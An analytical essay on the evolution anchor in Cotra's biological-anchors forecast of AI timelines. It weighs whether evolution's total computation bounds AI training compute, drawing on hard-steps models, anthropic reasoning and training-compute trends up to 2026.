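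The dialogue's Open Philanthropy character makes a similar point about Cotra's median date of 2050, arguing that if it is predictably too late, it must at least be a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that." He now says that the biological estimate gives very little information about when AI will arrive, and separately that Cotra's dates look too late according to his own model.

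Yudkowsky could say the same about evolution's total. Someone can think that engineers will need less than 10^43 FLOP based on their knowledge of engineering alone. He calls his story about 1960 "nothing but a clever argument" for people who insist on using biology. He prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which performed perhaps 10^8 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^16 in ten years. If the true requirement is close to that, an upper bound of 10^41 is correct but almost useless.

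His argument about knowledge is also incomplete. It shows that the computation required falls as engineers learn more, but the starting point is what ignorant engineers would need to re-run evolution on a computer. That could be well above 10^41 FLOP if they also had to simulate the animals' surroundings. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, expected Yudkowsky to agree that evolution is an upper bound on how much searching people will have to do, but thought he might still object that it isn't obvious how to convert an amount of searching into computation.

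### Leaves, kidneys and memory cards

The upper bound would be more convincing if engineers usually matched evolution when they tried. For Cotra's report, Paul Christiano compared natural designs with artificial ones that do the same job. According to Astral Codex Ten, the natural designs are usually better, typically by a few orders of magnitude, but the estimates differ from one another by up to five orders of magnitude. Cotra used this comparison and a looser one between AI systems and animals when she assumed that a human-level AI would take ten times as much computation to run as a brain.

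Public figures for a few cases show how widely such ratios vary:

| Task | Natural design | Engineered design | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing sunlight | A crop plant stores 1–2% of the energy | A solar panel converts about 22% | Engineers, by 10 to 20 times |
| Speed in level flight | A common swift, about 110 km/h | An airliner, about 900 km/h | Engineers, by 8 times |
| Computing with a joule | The brain, 5 × 10^13 FLOP | An H100, 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP | Nature, by about 35 times |
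| Filtering blood, by weight | Two kidneys weigh 0.3 kg | An 80 kg dialysis machine does about a tenth as much | Nature, by about 3,000 times |
| Storing data in a gram | DNA, 2 × 10^21 bits | A memory card, 3 × 10^13 bits | Nature, by about 60 million times |

The answer depends heavily on what one measures. An airliner is faster than a swift, but it can't catch insects or lay eggs. A solar panel captures more energy than a leaf, but a plant grows its own leaves and replaces them when they fall. Adding or removing one row could shift the average by an order of magnitude.

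The research group AI Impacts set out a plan for a more systematic comparison in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). It listed 32 candidate problems, ranging from jumping and adhesiveness to liver function. For each, the group wanted to record how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's performance, to match it and to double it, and whether the first designs to match evolution were as efficient as the natural ones. If the answers were similar across many problems, AI Impacts would expect AI to follow the same pattern. The published plan has no results, so nobody can yet use it to estimate how large the gap usually is.

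Ratios like these also change over time. The first practical silicon solar cell, which Bell Labs demonstrated in 1954, converted about 6% of sunlight, 3 to 6 times as much as a crop plant stores. That ratio has since grown to between 10 and 20. Alexander used the same example in Astral Codex Ten to show that such ratios change, but his claim that solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago doesn't fit these figures. A forecaster who uses such a ratio for AI therefore has to say which year's engineering it describes.

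David Schneider-Joseph raised this problem in a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. He said Cotra judged machine learning to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, based on cases such as dialysis machines, solar panels and the number of operations a V100 chip performs per watt. Most of those cases have nothing to do with how good machine learning algorithms were in 2020. Schneider-Joseph argued that they would have led to much the same estimate twenty years earlier or later, although the algorithms changed enormously.

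Alexander presented this as an open question and asked whether everybody had missed it. The criticism seems right about dialysis and solar panels, which can show at most how well engineers do in general. Alexander didn't reconcile the 2.5 orders of magnitude with the single order of magnitude he had reported in 2022, and it isn't clear how the two fit together.

Even an accurate ratio would be the wrong quantity for the evolution anchor, which is about how much computation it takes to find a design. The efficiency of the finished design affects how much computation an AI uses when it runs. A design can be worse than nature's and still take far fewer trials to find. The Wright brothers tested about 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901, a tiny number compared with the lives of all the animals in which birds' wings evolved. Their aeroplane was far worse than a bird at almost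 everything a bird does.

Successful inventions are a biased sample, though. Bostrom lists self-repair, immune defence and the growth of a body from a single cell as things engineers still can't do nearly as well as nature. So engineers haven't always matched evolution in the decades they have had so far. The upper bound can still hold if engineers can imitate the process of evolution even where they can't yet match its products.

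### Three ways the bound can fail

**The design may be out of reach.** More computation helps only if the method can use it. Mark Xu, another commenter on the dialogue, suggested that every algorithm has a range of computation in which adding more makes it better, beyond which returns fall steeply. Natural selection was still producing new kinds of animal at 10^41 FLOP, but it was working with DNA and chemistry. An evolutionary program that works with computer code might stop improving at 10^25 FLOP.

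Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Xu that biology would give an upper bound under two conditions. First, engineers must quickly find the best algorithm for whatever amount of computation they have, or at least the best in some wide class of algorithms. Second, evolution must have been unable to find anything outside that class. Engineers would then match biology once they had as much computation, and sooner if biology's algorithm wasn't the best one. She found it suspicious to assume that performance would keep rising smoothly with computation across very different algorithms. Nobody has shown that the second condition holds, since nobody knows how to describe the range of brain designs that DNA can produce.

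Yudkowsky makes the same kind of objection to Cotra's neural network hypotheses. When the Open Philanthropy character suggests that they at least supply a soft upper bound, Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the network "can, in fact, work at all", which he considers probably false. Karnofsky disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He didn't expect GPT-3's exact design to be enough, but he thought that something not far from it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

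The evolution anchor is based on a process that certainly produced general intelligence, and in 2021 nobody could say the same of a brain-sized neural network. But evolution did this on a planet, with living things, while the upper bound is about a copy of evolution run on a computer.

**The computation may take too long.** A nerve signal lasts about a millisecond, so a program that simulates nerves needs time steps of about that length. Evolution's 10^16 seconds contain 10^19 such steps, and the program has to run them in order because what an animal does next depends on what has already happened to it. Extra chips let the program simulate more animals at once, but they don't let it skip ahead. If each step took a microsecond to compute, which is fast for a large number of chips that have to exchange data, the run would last about 300,000 years.

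Shorter lives would matter most here. If evolution needed a billion generations and each animal lived for one simulated hour, the run would take about 110 years. At one minute each, it would take about two years, but a minute is too short to test an animal whose advantage is learning.

Energy is another obstacle. Performing 10^41 FLOP on an ordinary computer would take about 270 years of the world's current electricity generation, even at the minimum energy that Landauer's principle allows at room temperature and with only 100 bits erased per FLOP. H100s would need hundreds of millions of years of that generation. So in practice engineers couldn't fall back on a full re-run of evolution, and the upper bound is useful only if they can make large savings first. The 10^35 FLOP for one line of descent would be much more manageable, since chips a thousand times as energy-efficient as an H100 could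 perform them with about eight months of the world's electricity.

**The total may leave out some of the computation needed.** A re-run of evolution could need more computation to simulate the animals' surroundings, and more again if Earth was lucky. Suppose that simulating the surroundings takes ten million times as much computation as simulating the nerves, as it would if every worm needed the equivalent of a small graphics card, and that it takes a thousand planets to get one success. A full re-run would then need 10^51 FLOP. If engineers could reduce this by ten orders of magnitude, the middle one of Bostrom's three guesses, they would need exactly 10^41 FLOP. If they could reduce it by only five, they would need 10^46 FLOP and the bound would fail.

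Those assumptions are pessimistic, and someone who had to re-run evolution would look hard for a world that took less computation to simulate. But they show that the wastefulness of natural selection isn't enough to defend the upper bound, because the waste has to be larger than the computation that Cotra's total leaves out.

I think a bound of this kind is probably right, mainly because engineers can do so much besides imitate evolution.

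### From a bound to a date

An upper bound on computation doesn't predict when AI will arrive. In Yudkowsky's account, the forecaster of 2006 made the mistake of concluding from evolution's total that general AI was a long way off. That conclusion required a lower bound, meaning some reason to think that engineers couldn't manage with much less computation, and evolution's total doesn't provide one.

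An upper bound can rule out some pessimistic forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that building a general AI will take no more computation than evolution used, and thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will be able to afford that much by 2100. If the two judgements are independent, they imply at least a 45% chance that somebody will be able to afford the computation for a general AI by then. The chance could be far higher, because a general AI may need much less than evolution used.

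The 50% doesn't come from biology. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue indefinitely. As Alexander explains the objection in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, if computation keeps getting cheaper forever, people will eventually be able to afford anything, even a simulation of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Alexander replied that this was only one of many background assumptions and that the model was still useful for calculating a date. But Nostalgebraist's point is strong for the evolution anchor, because the higher a bound is, the longer the trends have to continue before anybody reaches it.

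Cotra's results depend heavily on the trends she assumes. In her main model, the evolution hypothesis alone gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, assuming that chips would get cheaper and better methods would lower the requirement to about 10^36 FLOP. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander instead assumed slower economic growth, less willingness to spend and a slower fall in the price of computation. These changes moved the whole model's median only from 2052 to about 2065, but under the evolution hypothesis alone, transformative AI would probably not arrive this century.

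Karnofsky describes a similar test in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*. The test assumes that hardware takes 3.5 years to double in efficiency and can never become more than 10,000 times as efficient as it was then. The weighted average of all the hypotheses still gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and the evolution hypothesis was the only one that gave a lower chance.

Cotra distinguished between obtaining the computation and having the AI. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her as saying that her model estimates when some project could obtain the computation needed to train a transformative model with current methods. She expected these estimates to be too optimistic about near dates such as 2025, because developers might have the computation but lack the data, the testing or the permission to use it. She thought they would be too pessimistic about distant dates such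 as 2075, because somebody would probably have found a completely different route by then.

The evolution anchor belongs almost entirely to that distant future, so by her reasoning the dates it gives should be too late. Karnofsky says he and Cotra also chose later dates than the arguments alone suggested, because they thought the burden of proof was on people who expect something so dramatic.

Someone who expects AI much sooner can accept the upper bound without changing their mind. Likewise, if someone expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, Karnofsky doesn't believe that the biological anchors method as a whole gives them an argument against that view.

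## Whether Earth's history was lucky

Evolution's 10^41 FLOP produced a general intelligence on the only planet where anybody has been able to check. If most planets with a history like Earth's fail, a success typically takes more computation than that. Suppose that one such planet in a million succeeds, and that a programmer simulates them one after another, stopping each run after 600 million years. On average, the programmer needs a million runs:

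10^6 runs × 10^41 FLOP per run = 10^47 FLOP

Because of the observation selection effect, we can't infer from our own existence how often evolution produces intelligence. Anyone who asks the question will find that evolution succeeded in their own past, whether the success rate is one in two or one in a trillion.

In their 2012 paper, Shulman and Bostrom compared two extreme possibilities. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that evolution reaches one on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The total computation evolution used on Earth would then be useless as an upper bound, because no improvement in method could make up for a factor of 10^1000.

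### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence alone is evidence for one of these possibilities. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you had been chosen at random from some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

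Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. Under self-sampling alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so your discovery makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under self-indication, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your discovery cancels this, leaving even odds.

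Self-sampling by itself does not favor either hypothesis about evolution, because under both, all the observers in the reference class live on planets where intelligence evolved. Self-indication multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, because that many times more planets would have people on them if that hypothesis were true. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

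Self-indication favours hypotheses with many observers in our particular situation, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no aliens in sight, so it doesn't imply that intelligence evolves on every Earth-like planet. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would appear as late as ours, and an earlier one might have settled the Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom think self-indication is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

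The rule also has consequences that many people find unacceptable. Anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Erdil, who proposed a correction for luck, rejects self-indication as unjustifiable. A forecaster who agrees with him has to look for evidence of luck in the history of life.

### Octopuses, crows and apes

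The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, so traits found in other animals can still be evidence of how easily those traits evolve. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example. Suppose that echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Observers can exist without echolocating animals, so finding such animals on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

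Intelligent animals outside the human line provide similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Nematodes also descend from it. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

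If only one in a thousand planets that started with such worms ever developed an animal this clever, the chance of Earth producing two more besides our own line, which had to succeed for us to exist, would be less than one in a million. So luck probably had little to do with getting from that worm to a crow or an ape, provided that the three successes were independent.

Intelligence may not have evolved independently in different groups of animals. Eyes have evolved in many groups, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the animals' common ancestor already had. Similarly, the wormlike common ancestor of intelligent animals may have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later and took extraordinary luck to evolve. A later accident could also have helped several groups at once. If birds and mammals could develop larger brains only after an asteroid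 killed off most of the dinosaurs, then crows and apes owe their intelligence partly to the same event. This second kind of luck matters less to engineers, who can remove whatever animals they like from a simulation.

Animals can also solve similar problems with brains that differ in how easily they can be extended. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. An octopus's way of thinking might be similarly hard to extend.

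In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three interpretations of these clever animals. The first is that human-level intelligence evolves easily from their starting point. The second is that the last stretch from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human is very unlikely. The third is that the common ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend. Only one species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence for the second interpretation, because the first species to get there may usually prevent a second from doing so. Humans have driven many other species to extinction and taken over the role of tool-using animal.

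### Carter's hard steps

The timing of events gives some information about that last stretch. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear. This is a strange coincidence, since biology has little to do with how long stars burn. If intelligence typically takes much less time than planets have available, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes much longer, only lucky planets produce it, and most of those do so late. Carter preferred the second explanation. According to *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years, so intelligence appeared later in the available time than it seemed to Carter.

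Carter's model divides evolution into easy steps and hard ones. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. Each hard step has a small, constant chance per year of happening once the previous one is complete. The chance of completing all of them is proportional to T^n, where T is the time available and n is the number of hard steps. With three hard steps, doubling the time makes success eight times as likely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) mentions cancer as another process with hard steps, since it typically takes six or seven unlikely mutations.

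On the few planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. The average time of step number m is

t(m) = m × H / (n + 1)

where H is the length of time for which the planet is habitable. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes H to be about 5.7 billion years for the Earth. With four steps, they would come on average 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years after the planet formed, and the last of these is close to the Earth's present age.

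The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain why the steps are evenly spaced however difficult each one is. Suppose many people each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The few who succeed will have opened each of the three hardest locks in roughly a quarter of an hour, because anyone who took much longer on one of them ran out of time. If the 100-hour lock took a million years instead, far fewer people would succeed, but their times would be about the same.

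The dates of Earth's transitions can help us count the hard steps, but we can't use them to work out how lucky each one was. The number of hard steps is fairly small. If a planet completes all n hard steps within its habitable time, the chance that it does so within the first fraction f of that time is f^n. If Earth finished after 80% of its time, that chance is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty. With hundreds of hard steps spread through the last few billion years, finishing that early would be almost impossible.

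Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, combined the dates of several transitions with priors meant to assume as little as possible. They concluded that the expected time for the transitions probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude". But if a step typically takes much longer than the Earth's lifetime, the dates look much the same whether it takes 10^11 years or 10^20, so the probability of the longer times comes mainly from the prior.

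### Were the steps improbable at all?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Researchers usually think these were improbable because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues point out that an innovation can look unique for other reasons.

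An event that seems to have happened only once may have also happened in lineages that died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their chloroplasts by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely believed that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* absorbed a different bacterium in much the same way about 100 million years ago, and we know of only three photosynthetic species of it. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known they existed.

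The first lineage to evolve an ability can also prevent others from evolving it. Early photosynthesisers may have outcompeted any rivals before those rivals could evolve working photosynthesis. The oxygen they released then destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have similarly displaced relatives such as the Neanderthals, though researchers still debate whether we caused their extinction.

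Carter couldn't think of a reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it was likely to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that the delay was due to a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years. If so, humans arrived late because 91% of the Earth's history had passed before they could have lived here. If large brains also depended on the rise in oxygen, they may have been impossible for up to a third of the 600 million years in the evolution anchor, a delay that an engineer could skip.

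Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge that their five candidates are spaced much as it predicts, about 840 million years apart on average. Watson defends the model but accepts that the planet caused delays. If D is the total time during which the next step couldn't happen, the average date of the last step becomes

t(n) = (n × H + D) / (n + 1)

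With delays of 1.5 billion years, two or three hard steps rather than four best fit Earth's history. Watson's most likely candidates are photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans.

Telescopes may eventually help settle part of this. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly not find planets where life has produced oxygen-rich air, while on the alternative view most long-lived planets with life should develop such air. But even a clear answer would only concern photosynthesis, which evolved billions of years before the first neuron.

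### The steps an engineer would have to repeat

An engineer who starts with a working computer doesn't need to create life or complex cells. Luck in those steps could explain why we see no aliens without adding any computation to the engineer's search. Mills and colleagues surveyed eight publications that propose hard steps, and most of the popular candidates are of this kind:

| Candidate step | Publications that include it | Before or after the first neurons |
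|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 of 8 | Before |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 5 of 8 | Before |
| Complex cells | 6 of 8 | Before |
| Animals with many cells | 4 of 8 | Before |
| Animal intelligence | 1 of 8 | After |
| *Homo sapiens* | 8 of 8 | After |

A few publications also propose later steps, such as the internal skeleton or life on land, which engineers could presumably do without. Animal intelligence is a weak candidate because it evolved separately in octopuses and crows. That leaves the emergence of humans, which all eight publications include.

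In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil argues that apes became human far too quickly for this to have been a hard step. If there were five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than 10 million years would be only about 1%. Erdil estimates that such a short gap would be typical only if there were roughly a hundred hard steps, which doesn't fit the rest of Earth's history.

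Watson includes humans because, as far as he can see, a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. The two views differ on when the wait began. If evolution needed an ape before it could take the final step, the wait was short and the step was probably easy. If any fairly complex animal could have taken it, the wait was about 500 million years, which is normal for a hard step. Both views are compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that at most one hard step has occurred since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

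Erdil first assumed that a forecaster should multiply evolution's total by the number of planets per success, as in the example of 10^47 FLOP. John Schulman objected in a comment that one long search is much more useful than many short ones. Erdil then used the hard-steps model to work out how much more useful. He started from Hanson's estimate of the distance between civilisations that spread visibly through space, and inferred that one arises for every 10^20 planets or so. Since the chance of success grows as T^n, a single planet would need about 10^(20/n) times as long to have a good chance:

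| Hard steps | Extra computation (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2 |

Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's plausible range as 3 to 12 steps, which implies a correction of 1.7 to 6.7 orders of magnitude. They record the correction as up to six orders of magnitude, for a maximum of 10^47 FLOP, or as zero if the abilities that matter evolved within the last 10 million years. The number of planets used to calculate the range may be too high, because a cube a billion light years across probably contains no more than about 10^17 stars. Using that figure would lower the top of the range from 6.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude.

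One reader asked whether Earth might just as easily have been unlucky, in which case a forecaster should widen the estimate in both directions. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* replies that the lack of visible aliens suggests something in our past was very lucky. But all of that luck could have been in an early step, such as the origin of life.

Erdil's table describes a planet that has to complete every step, while an engineer would have to repeat only the steps that came after the first neurons. If there is one such step, and all n steps were equally unlikely, its chance of success is 10^(-20/n), so the engineer needs about 10^(20/n) times as much computation, the same as in the table. Two such steps wouldn't necessarily need much more. If the engineer could recognise the first success and save a copy of the simulation, later attempts could start from there, and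 the computation for the two steps would add up instead of multiplying.

However, the steps needn't be equally unlikely. If the origin of life accounts for most of the 20 orders of magnitude, the emergence of humans accounts for few of them. If the emergence of humans accounts for most of them, re-running evolution could take 10^60 FLOP or more. We can't tell from the dates which is true, for the same reason that we can't tell from the successful times which lock was hardest.

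A reasonable range for luck since the first neurons is therefore zero to about seven orders of magnitude, with a small chance of much more. The low end seems more likely to me because intelligence evolved several times in animals and the step to human intelligence may have been quick. At the high end, evolution's total computation would remain an upper bound only if engineers searched about ten million times as efficiently as natural selection did.

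Luck is hardest to rule out when it concerns a step that happened only once in evolution. Suppose that nervous systems evolve easily, but that the first type to appear takes over and most types can never support human-level intelligence. Most planets would then reach a dead end early. A planet with the right type would develop on a normal schedule, so its inhabitants could not tell how lucky it had been from the timing of its evolution or from the clever animals descended from that first nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom note that human engineers could reach similar dead ends, but that people are better than natural selection at abandoning an approach and trying another.

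## What AI training since 2020 shows

When Cotra wrote her report, the most advanced language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers have since increased training compute more than a thousandfold, but their largest training runs are still about fourteen orders of magnitude below evolution's total.

### How far training has come

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it has identified, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may have used more, but companies often keep the figure secret. Epoch AI sometimes has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, and those estimates can't be used as evidence of how scores depend on compute.

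Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an unofficial estimate based on the chips and power that companies are likely to have.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^41 divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^15 |
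| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Largest models of 2026 (Nesov) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^13 |
| Largest models of 2028 (Nesov) | 2 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Largest models of 2031 (Nesov) | 2.2 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^11 |

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 2046. Nesov expects much slower growth, elevenfold between 2028 and 2031, and at that rate compute would reach that level in about 2065. Electricity supply would probably stop the growth long before either date, unless chips became enormously more efficient.

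More computation doesn't always produce a better model. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. The computation used to train the first general AI will therefore depend partly on which company builds it.

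### Is it general intelligence yet?

The strongest AI systems now do well on tests meant to be very hard for them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players have to work out for themselves. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says in the announcement that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Researchers are using AI too, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

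Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman greeted Astra by saying artificial general intelligence was here. According to the software company MindStudio, ARC Prize's team cautioned that a perfect score on its test doesn't prove general intelligence. MindStudio also pointed out that OpenAI's chart compared Astra with older models that had taken the test under less favourable conditions. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave some of its staff's work to six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it sets for employees.

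Some of this disagreement is about definitions. In the comments on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that 10 or 20 years ago, anyone would have called a program that writes poetry, describes images and writes code a general AI. A second reader agreed, and said people had changed the definition to at least human-level ability because they had expected something more exciting. A third thought AI and people might never be "roughly equal", because AI is already much better at some things and much worse at others. Cotra's target avoids some of this problem because it requires AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and no system has done that yet.

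### What a general AI would imply about the conversion factor

Suppose that somebody builds a general AI with a training run of C FLOP. The conversion factor is then

c = 10^41 / C

Evolution's total compute is 17.5 orders of magnitude greater than GPT-3's training compute. The last column of the table below shows what share of those orders of magnitude developers would not have needed.

| C (FLOP) | Implied c | Error of the point estimate | Upper bound | Range left unused |
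|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 14 orders of magnitude too high | Holds | 80% |
| 10^30 | 10^11 | 11 orders of magnitude too high | Holds | 63% |
| 10^35 | 10^6 | 6 orders of magnitude too high | Holds | 34% |

The point estimate is wrong in every row, but Cotra gave it a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP would be slightly more than one standard deviation below her median, which isn't surprising. A requirement of 10^27 FLOP would be nearly three below, which would count heavily against the evolution hypothesis even with the longer tail she allowed on the low side.

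However, Cotra's estimate was for 2020 methods, so a fair test has to adjust C for later improvements. Suppose a general AI arrives in 2027 with 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, it would have needed about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, and c for engineers in 2020 would be about 5 × 10^10. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, it would have needed 10^34 FLOP, and c would be 10^7. The original estimate could therefore appear wrong by 14 orders of magnitude if the forecaster ignores algorithmic progress, or by seven if the forecaster adjusts for tenfold yearly improvement.

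The implied c also combines several quantities. If evolution succeeded on only one planet in a thousand, and simulating the surroundings took 99 times as much computation as simulating the nerves, evolution's whole search would take 10^46 FLOP. A general AI trained with 10^27 FLOP would then mean that engineers searched 10^19 times as efficiently as evolution. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, so including experiments and other research computing would lower c about tenfold.

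The upper bound on the requirement is 10^41 FLOP, so a low C can't refute it. Somebody would have to show that engineers need more than that, and nobody can run such an experiment in the foreseeable future. Any general AI that people build soon will therefore be consistent with the bound.

This is weak support for the bound, since a ceiling of 10^60 FLOP would pass the same test. The main argument for using evolution's total as a ceiling is that engineers could have re-run natural selection with 10^41 FLOP. A general AI trained on human text would make that argument unnecessary without showing that it was correct.

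If today's methods needed only more computation, we could also use the absence of a general AI to put a bound on c. Nesov's figure for the largest models of 2026 would then imply that C is above 1.3 × 10^27 and c is below 8 × 10^13. If developers need a new method instead, we can infer much less about c from the failure of current systems.

### Why Cotra's date was too late

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* analyses Cotra's error using a report card that John Crox published in 2025 on Tom Davidson's updated version of her model. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data implied 10.7-fold growth, from a 3.6-fold increase in computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms. The article gives Cotra's evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but her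 figure was 10^41.

Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this low estimate accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. She also didn't account for training runs getting longer, which Epoch AI says has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

These differences greatly affect the projected dates. Cotra's medium-horizon median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Effective compute would take 20 years to grow by that much at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 11 years at 10.7-fold growth.

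Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Her main source, a study by Hernandez and Brown, measured progress against a fixed standard, the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Alexander says later research found that measured progress could vary by an order of magnitude depending on the task's difficulty. Matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already found many of the available ways to reduce the computation needed.

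Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts general AI in 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers, but faster growth explains less of the new date than he suggests. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date for full economic automation only to about 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.

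One reader at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have largely determined Cotra's date. The reader thought that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else so that the result still sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that the study she used was the only one on algorithmic progress available at the time, so she had little choice of figure. The reader pointed out that Cotra made about five other changes to the model when she later shortened her timelines, so it had other parts she could adjust.

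The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. Alexander found that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The evolution anchor also had a weight of only 10%. Even if it gave no chance of transformative AI by 2052, the model's median date, removing it and dividing its weight among the other possibilities would raise the probability by that date from 50% to about 56%. The forecast would have been too late with or without the anchor, so its failure doesn't show whether the comparison with evolution is sound.

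### An anchor that falls every year

Cotra's evolution anchor falls over time because she assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two years. At that rate, it would drop from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to its minimum of 10^36 in about 2053. Meanwhile, the largest affordable training run would keep growing, and the forecast would be the date when it reached the falling requirement.

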